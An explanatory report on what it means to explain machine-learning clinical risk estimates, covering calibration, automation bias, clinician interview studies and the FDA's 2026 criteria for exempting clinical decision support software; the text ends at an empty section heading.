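# Explainability requirements for machine-learning clinical decision support in safety-critical settings

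## What a clinical risk estimate is and what it means to explain one

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or advice for a decision about care. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) cites a list of examples that includes alerts and reminders, order sets, data summaries and diagnostic support. Requests for explanation centre on software that outputs a risk estimate, the probability that a named event, such as sepsis, cardiac arrest or death, will happen to a patient within a stated time. Developers increasingly build such software with machine learning, in which a computer procedure fits the rule for calculating the risk to past data instead of a person writing it. The resulting model can be too large for anyone to read, so clinicians, patients and regulators ask for an explanation,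 meaning information about why the model gave its output.

Risk estimation in this sense concerns future outcomes. *Explainable AI for Clinical Risk Prediction* (Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu, 2023) distinguishes it from diagnosis, where the software helps detect a disease that is usually already present.

### From past patients to a probability

Training uses the records of patients whose outcomes are already known. Each record holds inputs (age, blood results, vital signs) and a label, say 1 for a patient who deteriorated within 24 hours and 0 for one who did not. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers. A simple regression may have a dozen of these numbers, and a neural network may have millions. Training adjusts them until the formula gives high outputs for patients labelled 1 and low outputs for patients labelled 0, as closely as the data allow. The software then applies the finished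 formula to new patients.

An invented model, small enough to work out by hand, shows that last step. It estimates the risk that a patient on a ward will deteriorate within 24 hours from two findings: high blood lactate (L), often a sign that tissues are short of oxygen, and fast breathing (R). Each is 1 if present and 0 if absent. Suppose that training has produced this formula:

log-odds = −3 + 1.2L + 0.8R + 0.6LR

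The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Modellers add terms on the log-odds scale because a sum can be any number, while a probability must stay between 0 and 1. Log-odds of z correspond to a probability of p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The last term of the formula, 0.6LR, is an interaction, so it contributes only when both findings are present. Each finding is either present or absent, so the formula has four possible results.

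| High lactate | Fast breathing | Log-odds | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | −3.0 | 4.7% |
| yes | no | −1.8 | 14.2% |
| no | yes | −2.2 | 10.0% |
| yes | yes | −0.4 | 40.1% |

The patient has both findings, so the log-odds are −0.4 and the estimated risk is 1/(1 + e^0.4), or about 40.1%. Without the interaction term, the estimate would have been 26.9%.

### Discrimination and calibration

Statisticians judge risk estimates on two separate properties. Discrimination is the extent to which patients who go on to have the event get higher estimates than patients who do not. The usual measure is the c statistic, which for yes-or-no outcomes equals the area under the ROC curve (AUROC or AUC). If every patient who had the event is paired with every patient who did not, the c statistic is the share of pairs in which the patient who had the event got the higher estimate. A value of 0.5 is no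 better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, use ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, to illustrate that the AUROC depends only on how patients are ranked. Dividing every ADNEX risk by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then be advised against advanced surgery.

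Calibration is agreement between stated risks and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 40 in 100 patients given a 40% risk have the event. Calibration matters because clinicians act when a risk reaches a threshold. Experts often recommend a 10% threshold for ADNEX, which amounts to accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each malignant tumour treated. That trade-off makes sense only if the 10% estimate is accurate. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes the effect of poor calibration, using a test of two calculators of ten-year cardiovascular risk in 2 million British patients. The NICE Framingham model had an AUC of 0.776 and QRISK2-2011 had 0.771, so Framingham ranked patients very slightly better, but it overestimated risk. At the traditional 20% threshold, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for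 treatment, compared with 110 for the well-calibrated QRISK2.

A model that is well calibrated in one hospital can be badly calibrated in another, because hospitals differ in how ill their patients are and how they measure things, and both change over time. *Validation of 30-Day Pediatric Hospital Readmission Risk Prediction Models* reports that, of three models tested at 47 other hospitals, one was adequately calibrated at 3 of them and the other two at 9 each. A very flexible model fitted to too few patients also tends to give risks that are too extreme. According to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of cardiac surgery models, appraisals across medicine have repeatedly found that machine-learning studies omit calibration more often than any other performance measure.

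Even good calibration describes groups of patients. Its strictest form requires the stated risk to match the observed frequency for every combination of inputs, which Van Calster and colleagues called a utopian goal in 2019. The invented model has four combinations, so a hospital could check each one. A model with fifty yes-or-no inputs has more than a quadrillion, and most patients would be the only one with their combination.

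### Risk under the usual treatment

The training data record outcomes in patients who had received treatment. So an estimate of 40% is the risk if staff treat this patient as similar patients were treated in the past. In *The risks of risk assessment*, van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024) call this risk "under current care" and use a model of death from pneumonia to show how it can mislead. The plan was to treat low-risk patients at home. The model rated patients with asthma as low risk because hospitals had often given them intensive care, and the care had worked. Treating them at home would have removed the care that kept their risk low.

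QRISK3, which British primary care uses for decisions about statins, has a milder form of the same problem. Its developers ignored statins that people started during the follow-up period, so a low estimate may partly reflect later treatment. *Prediction meets causal inference* (2020) concludes that such a model carries over to new patients only where treatment is assigned by the same policy as in the original data. On a ward that already sends everyone with high lactate and fast breathing straight to intensive care, far fewer than 40 in 100 might deteriorate. The 40% is also not the risk if the doctor does nothing, though a doctor deciding on treatment might well read it that way.

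### Safety-critical settings and automation bias

A setting is safety-critical when a wrong or late decision can directly cause death or serious harm, as in intensive care, anaesthesia or emergency triage. Many decisions in these settings are also time-critical, meaning that the clinician has little time to check advice before acting. Some safety-critical decisions allow more time. A wrong dose of chemotherapy can kill, but the oncologist usually has hours to check it. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes a worrying case in which a usually reliable model receives data on a patient unlike those it was trained on and predicts a low risk with high confidence, and a busy clinician stops considering alternatives.

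Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, reviewed its frequency and causes. It produces errors of commission, where a clinician follows bad advice, and errors of omission, where a clinician fails to act because no advice came. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured both. They gave 120 senior medical students nine fictional cases in a simulated prescribing system, each with one dangerous prescription on the list. The students missed the dangerous prescription in 49% of cases with no alerts and in 8% with correct alerts. When the system flagged a safe drug but not the dangerous one, they missed the dangerous drug in 78% of cases. They also left out the safe drug in 64% of cases, compared with 7% when there were no alerts. The researchers had warned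 the students that alerts were occasionally wrong and had built a drug reference into the system for checking.

Experience reduces clinicians' deference to wrong AI suggestions but does not eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate from a study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The product did not exist, and 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong, so the figures measure deference to what readers believed was AI and cannot be used as estimates of error rates in practice.

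*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* lists workload, task complexity and time constraints among the factors that make automation bias more likely. According to JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, the FDA's guidance also links automation bias to time-sensitive decisions. But in an experiment by Lyell and colleagues, neither interruptions nor more complex cases made a detectable difference, although they did not vary the time allowed.

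Advocates of explanation hope that clinicians who can see the reasons for an estimate will catch the bad ones. Whether they can do this depends on what those reasons explain.

### What "why 40%?" can mean

When a doctor sees a risk estimate of 40% and asks why, one answer is to describe who built the model, which patients' data they used, what it is for and how it performed in tests. Providing this information is called transparency. Mesinovic and colleagues stress that transparency concerns the whole system around the model, from motivation to validation, and need not cover the model's internal method. A hospital could therefore have complete documentation for a model whose calculations nobody can follow.

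Another reply describes the calculation. The log-odds start at −3, high lactate adds 1.2, fast breathing adds 0.8, and the two together add another 0.6. This description is exact and complete for the invented model, but it gives no reason to believe the number. If a developer had mistakenly typed 2.6 instead of 0.6, the screen would show 83%, and a description of that calculation would be just as accurate.

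A justification of the 40% estimate consists of grounds for believing it is right for this patient, and most of those grounds lie outside the formula. They include the facts that about 40 in 100 earlier patients with both findings deteriorated in a similar hospital under similar care, that the blood sample came from this patient, and that nothing the model leaves out, such as a known harmless reason for the fast breathing, sets the patient apart. If the laboratory swapped the tubes, the description of the calculation would still be true, but the estimate would no longer be justified. Camburu, whose definition *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes, distinguishes an accurate account of how a model reaches its decision from correct grounds for the answer, which do not depend on the model. Writers on medical AI often confuse the two. Mesinovic and colleagues themselves write that an explainable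 model "can provide sufficient justification of its decisions", but an accurate account of a faulty calculation does not justify its result.

Or the doctor may want to know what is making the patient ill. It could be an infection, a bleed or a failing heart, none of which has a term in the invented model. Lactate and breathing rate are in the formula because they accompany deterioration in the data, whether or not they cause it. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) mentions a model of death in intensive care in which a visit from a priest was a strong predictor. The visit clearly did not cause the deaths, but other cases are less obvious. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a woman who smokes and takes blood pressure tablets, for whom a New Zealand model gives a five-year cardiovascular risk of 11%. If the same woman is entered without the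 tablets, the risk is 8%. Most likely, earlier episodes of high blood pressure had both led doctors to prescribe the tablets and raised the risk, so the difference is not a reason to stop taking them.

### Local and global, inherent and post hoc, faithful and plausible

Most technical work on explainability deals with describing the calculation. A global explanation covers the whole model, as the formula does here. A local explanation covers one output, as the sum −3 + 1.2 + 0.8 + 0.6 does for this patient.

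An inherently interpretable model is one whose calculation a person can read and check, such as a points score or a small decision tree. For a model that nobody can read, a separate procedure can compute an explanation after training, called a post hoc explanation. The widely used procedures SHAP and LIME identify which inputs influenced an output. They need a rule for dividing credit among the inputs because one input's effect can depend on another. In the invented model, for example, high lactate adds about 9 percentage points for a patient who breathes normally and about 30 for one who breathes fast.

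Authors define "explainability" differently. Abgrall and colleagues associate it mainly with post hoc techniques for opaque models, while Mesinovic and colleagues use it more broadly to include interpretability, fairness and the user's experience. Combi, Amico and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *A manifesto on explainability for artificial intelligence in medicine* that the border between methods built into a model and those added afterwards is sometimes subtle.

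There is more agreement on how an explanation can go wrong. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it describes what the model actually computed, and plausible to the degree that it looks right to a clinician. If the screen said "40%, because the temperature and white cell count suggest sepsis", many doctors would accept the explanation, but it would be unfaithful because the invented model has neither input. The explanation that cites the priest's visit is faithful but looks absurd. Jacovi and Goldberg, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind where legal consequences follow. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as the power to convince people of a prediction, whether or not the model was correct. A plausible explanation is therefore a hazard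 in a clinic prone to automation bias, because it can lead clinicians to accept a wrong prediction.

### Who asks, and for what

Combi and colleagues argue that an explanation has to fit both the person who receives it and that person's purpose. In the case of the patient at 40%, the questions are roughly as follows.

| Who asks | Typical question | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Has the model picked up an accident of the data, and how do I correct it? | A faithful description of the calculation |
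| Hospital | Will it work on our patients, and how will we notice if it stops working? | Transparency about the product, and calibration measured locally |
| Regulator | Is it safe for its stated use, and can a clinician review the basis of its advice? | Transparency, test results and, for some software, the reasons behind each recommendation |
| Patient | Why are you moving me to intensive care? | The medical cause and the justification, in plain words |
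| Clinician | Should I act on this number, for this patient, now? | A justification |

The regulator's second question comes from US law. The law exempts some software from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, it is intended to let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations rather than rely primarily on them. Abgrall and colleagues observe that engineers want to see a system's inner workings so that they can debug them, whereas clinicians care about the clinical relevance of the output. Clinicians also differ in when they want explanations. According to Combi and colleagues, occasional users often want them at every stage, while experienced staff who use a system daily may want them only for rare or unexpected results, such as a 40% risk estimate for a patient who looks well.

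## Why clinicians ask for reasons, and which reasons support a risk estimate

A doctor who receives a risk estimate of 40.1% has to combine it with everything else she knows about the patient, so she needs to know what the estimate already takes into account. Suppose the patient in the invented model, who has high lactate and fast breathing, also has mottled skin, a sign of poor circulation. The model has no input for skin. If mottled skin is twice as common among such patients who go on to deteriorate as among those who do not, the doctor should double the odds of deterioration from 0.67 to 1.34, which raises the risk to about 57%. Fast breathing is also a bad sign, but the estimate already includes it, and a doctor who does not know this may raise the estimate for it again.

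Clinicians often have information that a model lacks. *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems* (Clark, Wragg and colleagues, 2024) describes how staff at a Bristol intensive care unit rely on "end-of-bed" information, which is what they learn by looking at the patient. One doctor gave the example of delirious patients who need constant attention to keep them safe, a need that is hard to capture in data. A nurse pointed out that a blood pressure of 120/80 is normal for most people but abnormal for some.

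The inputs may also be wrong. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, quote an emergency physician who complained of "a lot of garbage" in recorded vital signs. A sensor that slips off a finger can produce a falsely low oxygen reading. If the screen shows that a high risk estimate depends on that reading, a nurse can put the sensor back and measure again.

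A doctor cannot choose a treatment from a probability of deterioration alone. She would give antibiotics for sepsis but not for a bleed, and the fluids that help a patient with sepsis can harm one with heart failure. In a well-equipped hospital, she can order a scan or ask a specialist to find the cause. *Designing AI tools to advance health equity* (Susanto, Lyell and colleagues, 2026) argues that explanations matter more in poorer countries, where confirmatory tests are scarce. It is an opinion article, but its reasoning is sound, because doctors who have fewer other ways to check an estimate depend more on the information that comes with it.

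Finally, doctors have to answer for their decisions, which is harder when they cannot contest the risk estimate. The clinicians interviewed in *What Clinicians Want* (Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues, 2019) saw explainability mainly as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. A junior doctor quoted in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026) expected such tools to become bargaining chips between clinical teams, because people trust data in black and white over someone's intuition. A doctor who thinks the 40% estimate is wrong needs something more specific than her intuition to challenge it.

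### The ethical and legal argument

In *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020) developed needs like these into a general argument for explainability. They examined decision support from technical, legal, medical and patient perspectives, then assessed it against four principles of medical ethics: autonomy, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. They concluded that omitting explainability threatens these principles and may harm individual and public health. Their analysis was conceptual and included no experiment.

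Amann and colleagues' legal argument covers informed consent, device approval and liability. The law requires doctors to give patients comprehensive information about a procedure beforehand. A patient about to have an MRI scan, for example, needs to know the core principles and the risks, but not every detail of how the scanner works. Amann and colleagues argue that doctors cannot give this information about an opaque system. They found that American and European device rules in 2020 contained only vague transparency requirements, and they expected the rules to tighten. On liability, they cite Hacker and colleagues, who think that contract and tort law will probably make explainability a prerequisite, since doctors may have to use a tool to avoid a malpractice suit. The courts had not settled the matter.

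The consent argument supports a weaker requirement than it seems to. Amann and colleagues say doctors should at least be able to explain what the system takes in, what it does with that input, what it puts out, and how it learned from examples. A doctor could explain all of this about a neural network that nobody can interpret. This minimum requires transparency about the product, but not a reason for this patient's 40% risk estimate.

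Amann and colleagues compare decision support systems with laboratory tests. Doctors understand in general how a lactate test works, and they use it even though they cannot explain any single result. Amann and colleagues therefore distinguish two levels of explainability. The first is how a system reaches its conclusions in general, shown for example by ranking its most important inputs, and the second is which inputs mattered for one prediction. They hold that some uses need only the first level, while others need the second to protect patients, because it may reveal an unusual pattern of inputs and thereby a false prediction.

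A sceptic can use the same comparison to argue the opposite, because hospitals trust the lactate test on evidence that it is reliable, not on an explanation of each result. Laboratories get that evidence by checking their machines against samples of known concentration. A ranking of inputs is also weaker than knowledge of the chemistry, since it only describes what the formula relies on, while the chemistry explains why the test responds to lactate. Amann and colleagues would answer that good performance is enough only where explanation is impossible. This assumes that the available explanations are faithful and that clinicians who see them catch more errors, and a conceptual analysis cannot establish either.

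### What clinicians say they want

Most of the evidence about what clinicians want comes from small studies of their responses to imagined alerts. Tonekaboni and colleagues interviewed ten clinicians at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. They were a convenience sample and already knew something about machine learning. The intensive care clinicians imagined an alarm for imminent cardiac arrest in a patient they had not been worried about, and the emergency clinicians imagined a patient who looked well but had a high risk score. Participants wanted to see the variables behind the prediction so that they could compare them with their own judgement. They did not expect perfect accuracy, and would accept a less accurate model if they knew why it underperformed.

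Clark and colleagues spoke to four nurses and three resident doctors in two group interviews of about 35 minutes each. Staffing problems kept consultants, the most senior doctors, from taking part. The participants asked for a short summary with further detail a click away, inside the software they already used. Rahman and colleagues interviewed 14 Australian critical-care experts (seven doctors and seven nurses), half of whom also wanted explanations to be simple, concise and optional. They expected junior staff and complex cases to need explanations most, and predicted that the need would fade as users became familiar with a tool, though none of them had used AI-driven decision support themselves.

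Darla and colleagues conducted the largest and newest of these studies, a survey of 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, mostly from intensive care and emergency departments. All of them rated transparency as important or very important, and 79% agreed that understanding how AI generates its outputs increases their trust. When asked about imagined patients, 75% would trust AI recommendations for a stable ward patient, compared with 44% for a critically ill one. Clinicians are therefore likely to want reasons most when treating critically ill patients, which is also when they have the least time to read them.

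The 11 follow-up interviews give some idea of what people meant by "transparency". Seven interviewees preferred a mock alert with a fuller explanation and a link to the study evidence over one with a brief recommendation. Such a link offers evidence that the advice works, not a description of the model. But the two alerts differed in several ways, so the preference cannot be attributed to the link alone.

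Rahman and colleagues also tested how participants respond when explanations disagree. They showed them a prototype that predicts deterioration up to eight hours ahead, along with the three main factors behind each prediction according to two post hoc methods. For one patient, the first method's top factor matched the vital sign that had triggered the hospital's alarm, but none of the second method's factors did. For the other patient, both methods identified the right vital sign but ranked it differently. The participants were largely untroubled. Several said that different pieces of evidence often lead to the same clinical decision, and one nurse said that she would take an accurate alert seriously even if the explanation was poor, because finding the cause was her job anyway.

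That tolerance is reasonable for the cases they saw, but every prediction in the exercise was correct. On a real ward, clinicians don't know in advance which alerts are correct, and it is harder to use explanations to spot a false one if two methods give different reasons. Twelve of the 14 participants also said that alignment with their own thinking fostered trust, which is a preference for plausibility rather than faithfulness.

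### Preference and benefit

A study from Pavia shows how much clinicians' preference for an explanation can differ from its benefit. Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, asked ten clinicians, five in infectious diseases and five in emergency medicine, to judge predictions of whether COVID-19 patients needed hospital care. Each clinician saw ten real cases with three explanations. SHAP showed how much each input pushed the prediction towards hospital or home. AraucanaXAI built a small decision tree, which can be read as if-then rules, around the patient's case. The third explanation came from a separate model, a Bayesian network, which represents the inputs as linked probabilities and is meant to be readable without added explanation.

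Both groups chose SHAP most often, infectious disease specialists in 72% of their cases and emergency physicians in 44%. The emergency physicians chose AraucanaXAI in 36%. One of them, thinking aloud, liked that AraucanaXAI's trees resembled the mental flowcharts emergency doctors use.

The researchers had deliberately given each clinician a set of cases in which the models got half wrong, and the clinicians knew that some predictions were wrong. They still agreed with 86% of the predictions on average. Even if they accepted all five correct predictions, they must also have accepted at least 3.6 of the five wrong ones, or 72%, despite having explanations they liked.

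The study shows that clinicians can find an explanation clear and useful while agreeing with a bad prediction, so ratings of this kind cannot replace experiments that measure decisions. It does not show that the explanations caused the agreement, because no group judged the cases without explanations and nobody recorded a decision before seeing the prediction. The wrong cases also seem to have been harder, and a prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what doctors had done during the pandemic, which may itself have been debatable in a borderline case.

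### What users of a working system relied on

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) uses machine learning to warn of sepsis. For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022), Henry, Kornfield and colleagues interviewed 13 physicians and seven nurses who had used TREWS for at least six months at a 285-bed US community hospital. These are the only clinicians in this group of studies who described a machine-learning system they used in their daily work.

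The clinicians were more interested in evidence that the sepsis system worked than in an explanation of how it worked. None fully understood the machine learning, and some wrongly believed the system only checked whether measurements had crossed fixed thresholds. A few were curious, but they did not think understanding its logic in an individual case would change their decisions. They relied on their own experience of the system, endorsements from colleagues and department heads, and what they knew of its development and validation. One emergency physician wanted to know about the validation population and "whether that group looks like the patients that I'm treating". When interviewers asked what would persuade them to act before symptoms appeared, their suggestions included clinical trial evidence and the experience of seeing a patient develop sepsis after someone had dismissed the alert.

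The clinicians were still given reasons. The TREWS page listed the measurements used in the model, with their values, and starred the most important ones. The hospital's version also held back each alert until there was a sign of organ dysfunction, so clinicians usually had something to verify at the bedside. The developers had trained the staff, answered their questions and changed the system in response to complaints. Users could do without the calculation partly because of these other supports. Henry and colleagues caution that such a warm reception may not be typical. Competing demands had also left users little time to explore the starred features.

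These interviews are more consistent with the Emory survey than they first appear. People who imagine an unfamiliar alert ask for transparency, while people who have worked with one for six months describe the checks they actually use. Neither group shows much interest in the mathematics.

### What each kind of reason can settle

Clinicians in these studies asked for several kinds of information, and each bears on a different doubt about the 40%.

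**Inputs used and missing.** A list of the inputs, with their values and measurement times, lets a doctor find any that are wrong or out of date. It also shows which information the model did not use. Suppose the patient had a seizure half an hour ago, which can raise lactate briefly without lasting danger. The list has no entry for seizures, so the doctor can infer that the 40% estimate is probably too high. The invented model gives 10% for a patient with fast breathing and normal lactate, so a better estimate may lie between 10% and 40%, but the list does not show where.

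**Trend over time.** One of the Bristol doctors said that "it's all about the trend", and ten of the 14 Australian participants wanted actionable data such as physiological trends rather than isolated routine figures. A lactate level that has risen from 1 to 4 means something different from one that has fallen from 8 to 4 after treatment, but the invented model registers both only as "high" and gives 40% for both. A trend can also expose a single false reading. It does not show why a value changed, since breathing may slow because pneumonia is resolving or because the patient is becoming exhausted. If the model uses only the latest values, a graph of the trend beside the estimate gives clinicians useful information but does not explain the model's output.

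**Feature attribution.** To choose its stars, TREWS replaced each measurement with the population average and ranked the measurements by how much the predicted risk changed. Suppose that, in the invented model, 20% of ward patients have high lactate and 25% have fast breathing. Replacing the patient's lactate value of 1 with the average of 0.2 lowers the risk from 40.1% to 13.7%, while replacing the breathing value with 0.25 lowers it only to 19.0%. Lactate therefore ranks first, and the doctor knows which measurement to repeat if she doubts the result. An attribution can also reveal that the model relies on something absurd, such as the priest's visit. But it cannot show that the model gives lactate the right weight. Lactate would still rank first with the mistyped interaction term of 2.6, for example. Nor does it show that lactate is making the patient ill, and another attribution method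 may produce a different ranking.

**Comparable patients and their outcomes.** If 40 of 100 earlier patients with the same findings deteriorated, the doctor has a direct reason to believe a risk estimate of 40%. If 4 of 10 did, the proportion is the same but the support is weak, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 74%. The support also depends on which patients count as similar. The Toronto clinicians pointed out that patients with the same outcome may have reached it by very different routes. Some were curious about which treatments similar patients had received and how they had fared, but they did not find this kind of explanation appealing for urgent decisions in intensive care or the emergency department. It seemed more promising to them for diagnosis.

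One way to support a risk estimate is to show that it matches a clinical guideline. A senior emergency clinician in Toronto said that an unexplained discrepancy between the model and the clinical protocol would make staff nervous. When the two agree, the doctor can defend her decision to colleagues on familiar grounds, but the estimate may still be inaccurate. The hospital that adopted TREWS had previously used an alert that fired when a patient had two signs of body-wide inflammation and one of organ dysfunction. In evaluations of similar criteria elsewhere, fewer than 20% of the patients who triggered an alert had sepsis. An estimate that differs from the protocol can still be correct, since an early warning is most valuable before a patient meets the standard criteria.

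**Uncertainty.** If a hospital moves patients to intensive care at 30% risk, a 40% estimate with a range of 37% to 43% supports moving the patient, but a range of 12% to 74% leaves the question open. Six of the Australian participants wanted the software to state its certainty or its potential for bias. The Toronto clinicians suggested showing a result only when the model was very certain, which would reduce false alarms but could also hide results for unusual patients who were very ill. A range calculated from past data usually assumes that the patient resembles earlier ones and that the inputs are correct. If either assumption is wrong, the estimate can be badly wrong even when the range is narrow.

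**Performance in patients like this one.** The TREWS users asked about this, and it bears most directly on whether to believe a risk estimate. Across five hospitals, TREWS flagged 82% of sepsis cases (its sensitivity), and 38% of the alerts that clinicians evaluated were confirmed as sepsis. A doctor who knows these figures will take an alert seriously without assuming that it is right, and will not treat the absence of an alert as proof that a patient doesn't have sepsis. But the figures describe groups, so a doctor cannot use them to detect an error in one patient's data, such as a blood sample that belongs to someone else. The more narrowly a hospital defines "patients like this one", the fewer cases it has for calculating them.

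**Suggested action.** Some of the Australian participants wanted software to propose specific tests. One senior doctor among them would trust it to list the patients he should see first, but not to choose drugs or doses. A resident doctor in Bristol was "really uncomfortable being recommended an action by the system" and worried that a menu of three options would stop him thinking of a fourth. A suggested action can address what to do next, which the 40% estimate does not, but it gives no reason to believe the estimate. It also needs its own evidence, because an estimate of risk under current care does not show how much a treatment would lower that risk. The mock alerts at Emory came from a trial of software that recommends a particular intravenous fluid for patients in whom an algorithm predicts a survival benefit, so the advice was based on an estimated treatment effect. The advice must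 also be feasible. Susanto and colleagues mention a tool that distinguishes types of stroke to decide who should travel by air ambulance, which would be of little use in a region without helicopters.

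## What regulators in the United States, the European Union and Britain require

The law partly determines how much of this information a clinician or patient receives. Medical device law covers software in the United States, the European Union and Britain, but they impose different duties and differ on who is owed an explanation and what that explanation must cover.

### United States: four criteria for exemption

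In the United States, software is a medical device if its developer intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, and the FDA can then require evidence that it is safe and effective. In December 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act removed some CDS from this definition. Software qualifies if its developer intends it to meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a system such as a heart monitor.
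2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for those recommendations independently, so that he or she need not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

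The FDA's guidance, reissued on 29 January 2026, sets out how the agency interprets the criteria. It does not bind developers or courts.

The limits on inputs alone exclude many hospital models from the exemption. Exempt software may analyse what the FDA calls medical information, such as a single blood result or a routine set of vital signs, but it may not analyse closely repeated measurements, which the FDA treats as a "pattern". Software that looks for deterioration in hourly oxygen and heart rate readings is therefore a device. The FDA accepts that there is a continuum between one sample and continuous sampling, and it allows exempt software to interpret a daily blood panel and list options for intravenous fluids. The invented model uses one lactate result and one breathing rate, so its inputs would probably qualify. A version that analysed hourly changes in both might not, although trends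 were among the things clinicians in Bristol and Australia most wanted.

The FDA also distinguishes software that informs a professional's judgement from software that directs it. A prioritised list of treatments for an irregular heartbeat counts as a recommendation, but a single definite diagnosis does not. Software that advises patients or their carers is not exempt.

### What the clinician must be able to review

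The requirement for independent review is the closest US device law comes to requiring an explanation. The FDA recommends that developers provide several kinds of information, but developers may use another approach if it also allows independent review. For the invented model, the recommended information would look roughly like this.

| What the FDA recommends | What the invented model would need |
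|---|---|
| The purpose, the intended user and the intended patients | Risk of deterioration within 24 hours, for doctors and nurses treating adults on general wards |
| The inputs, how to obtain them, why they matter and how good the data must be | Definitions of "high" lactate and "fast" breathing, and a limit on the age of the blood sample |
| A plain summary of the method | A regression fitted to the records of past patients |
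| A description of the data | The hospitals and patients it came from, and whether the developer tested the model on separate patients |
| Results of validation studies | Discrimination and calibration, including groups in which performance varies or remains untested |
| Relevant facts about this patient, and what is unknown | Both findings, with a warning if a value is missing, corrupted or unexpected |

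Most of this describes the product, and only the last row changes from one patient to the next. The FDA adds that clinicians will understand a recommendation better if they can see how the software applied its logic to the patient, for example by matching the patient's data to the criteria in a guideline. It also advises developers to put the information most relevant to the decision first and make further detail available to those who want it, much as the clinicians in Bristol requested.

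The FDA's examples show how demanding the test can be. In one, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails because its developer does not adequately disclose the inputs, gives too little detail about the development and validation data, and does not show which key variables influenced the recommendations. It fails even though the decision is not urgent and the developer trained the software on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and described its purpose, users and outputs. In another, software that ranks treatments for depression by searching a database of clinical studies fails because users cannot open the full study reports or see which studies best match their patient.

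In one successful example, software uses the average number of steps a patient with chronic lung disease walks each day to suggest options such as a scan or an office visit. It shows the patient's figures beside those of people of similar age and disease severity, and flags days with missing data. Some of the Toronto clinicians found a similar comparison promising for less urgent decisions.

The mammogram example implies that a developer may have to show which inputs mattered for an individual recommendation. A readable points score could do this, as could a feature attribution for a model that nobody can read. But the FDA sets no test for whether an explanation matches the model's calculation, so a developer could in principle satisfy the FDA's recommendation with a list of variables that misdescribes it. The agency does not exclude complex models either. At a March 2026 town hall, published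 as *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an FDA official confirmed that software built on a large language model could qualify if it sufficiently enabled independent review.

The test also covers what developers disclose about the software, not how well it performs. The FDA does not routinely check the calibration of exempt software before hospitals use it. A cardiovascular calculator that overestimated risk as badly as NICE Framingham could come with an accurate validation report, leaving clinicians to notice the problem and decide what to do about it.

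### Why urgent tools cannot qualify

The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the requirement for independent review, however good the explanation, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for that review. It also cites automation bias, which it says increases when a situation requires urgent action. For that claim it cites a 2004 aerospace conference paper by M. L. Cummings, not a clinical experiment.

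The FDA illustrates the rule with two cardiovascular tools. One predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for a hormone that indicates strain on the heart. The agency does not intend to enforce device requirements against this tool if a single risk estimate is clinically appropriate and the software meets the remaining criteria. The other tool has the same functions but predicts an event in the next 24 hours, and the FDA will regulate it as a device.

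Software that estimates the risk of death or complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant can avoid enforcement when doctors use it for planning before the operation. Software that predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation of care, is subject to enforcement. An alarm for stroke or sepsis is a device even if it uses only information from the medical record.

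A developer cannot avoid device regulation by adding a better explanation to a sepsis alarm. Independent review is a condition of exemption, not a requirement for software that the FDA already regulates as a device. The only US device rule based on whether clinicians can review the reasons for a recommendation therefore excludes tools for critically ill patients, for whom clinicians in the Emory survey were least willing to trust AI recommendations. The FDA's position is consistent, since an explanation that nobody has time to read offers little protection. Experiments discussed later in this report test the agency's assumption that clinicians who do have time will use the explanation to catch bad advice.

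The line between device and non-device software is less clear than the paired example suggests. At the FDA town hall, the same official said that software is not automatically a device because it predicts harm within 24 hours, is used in acute care or issues an alert. Its status depends on whether the clinician has enough time to consider the basis for the recommendation. The invented model predicts deterioration within 24 hours, so its status would depend on how staff were meant to use the 40% figure. It would almost certainly be a device if the hospital used it to call an emergency team, but the developer could argue otherwise if doctors used it to plan the next morning's ward round.

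### What changed from 2022, and what critics object to

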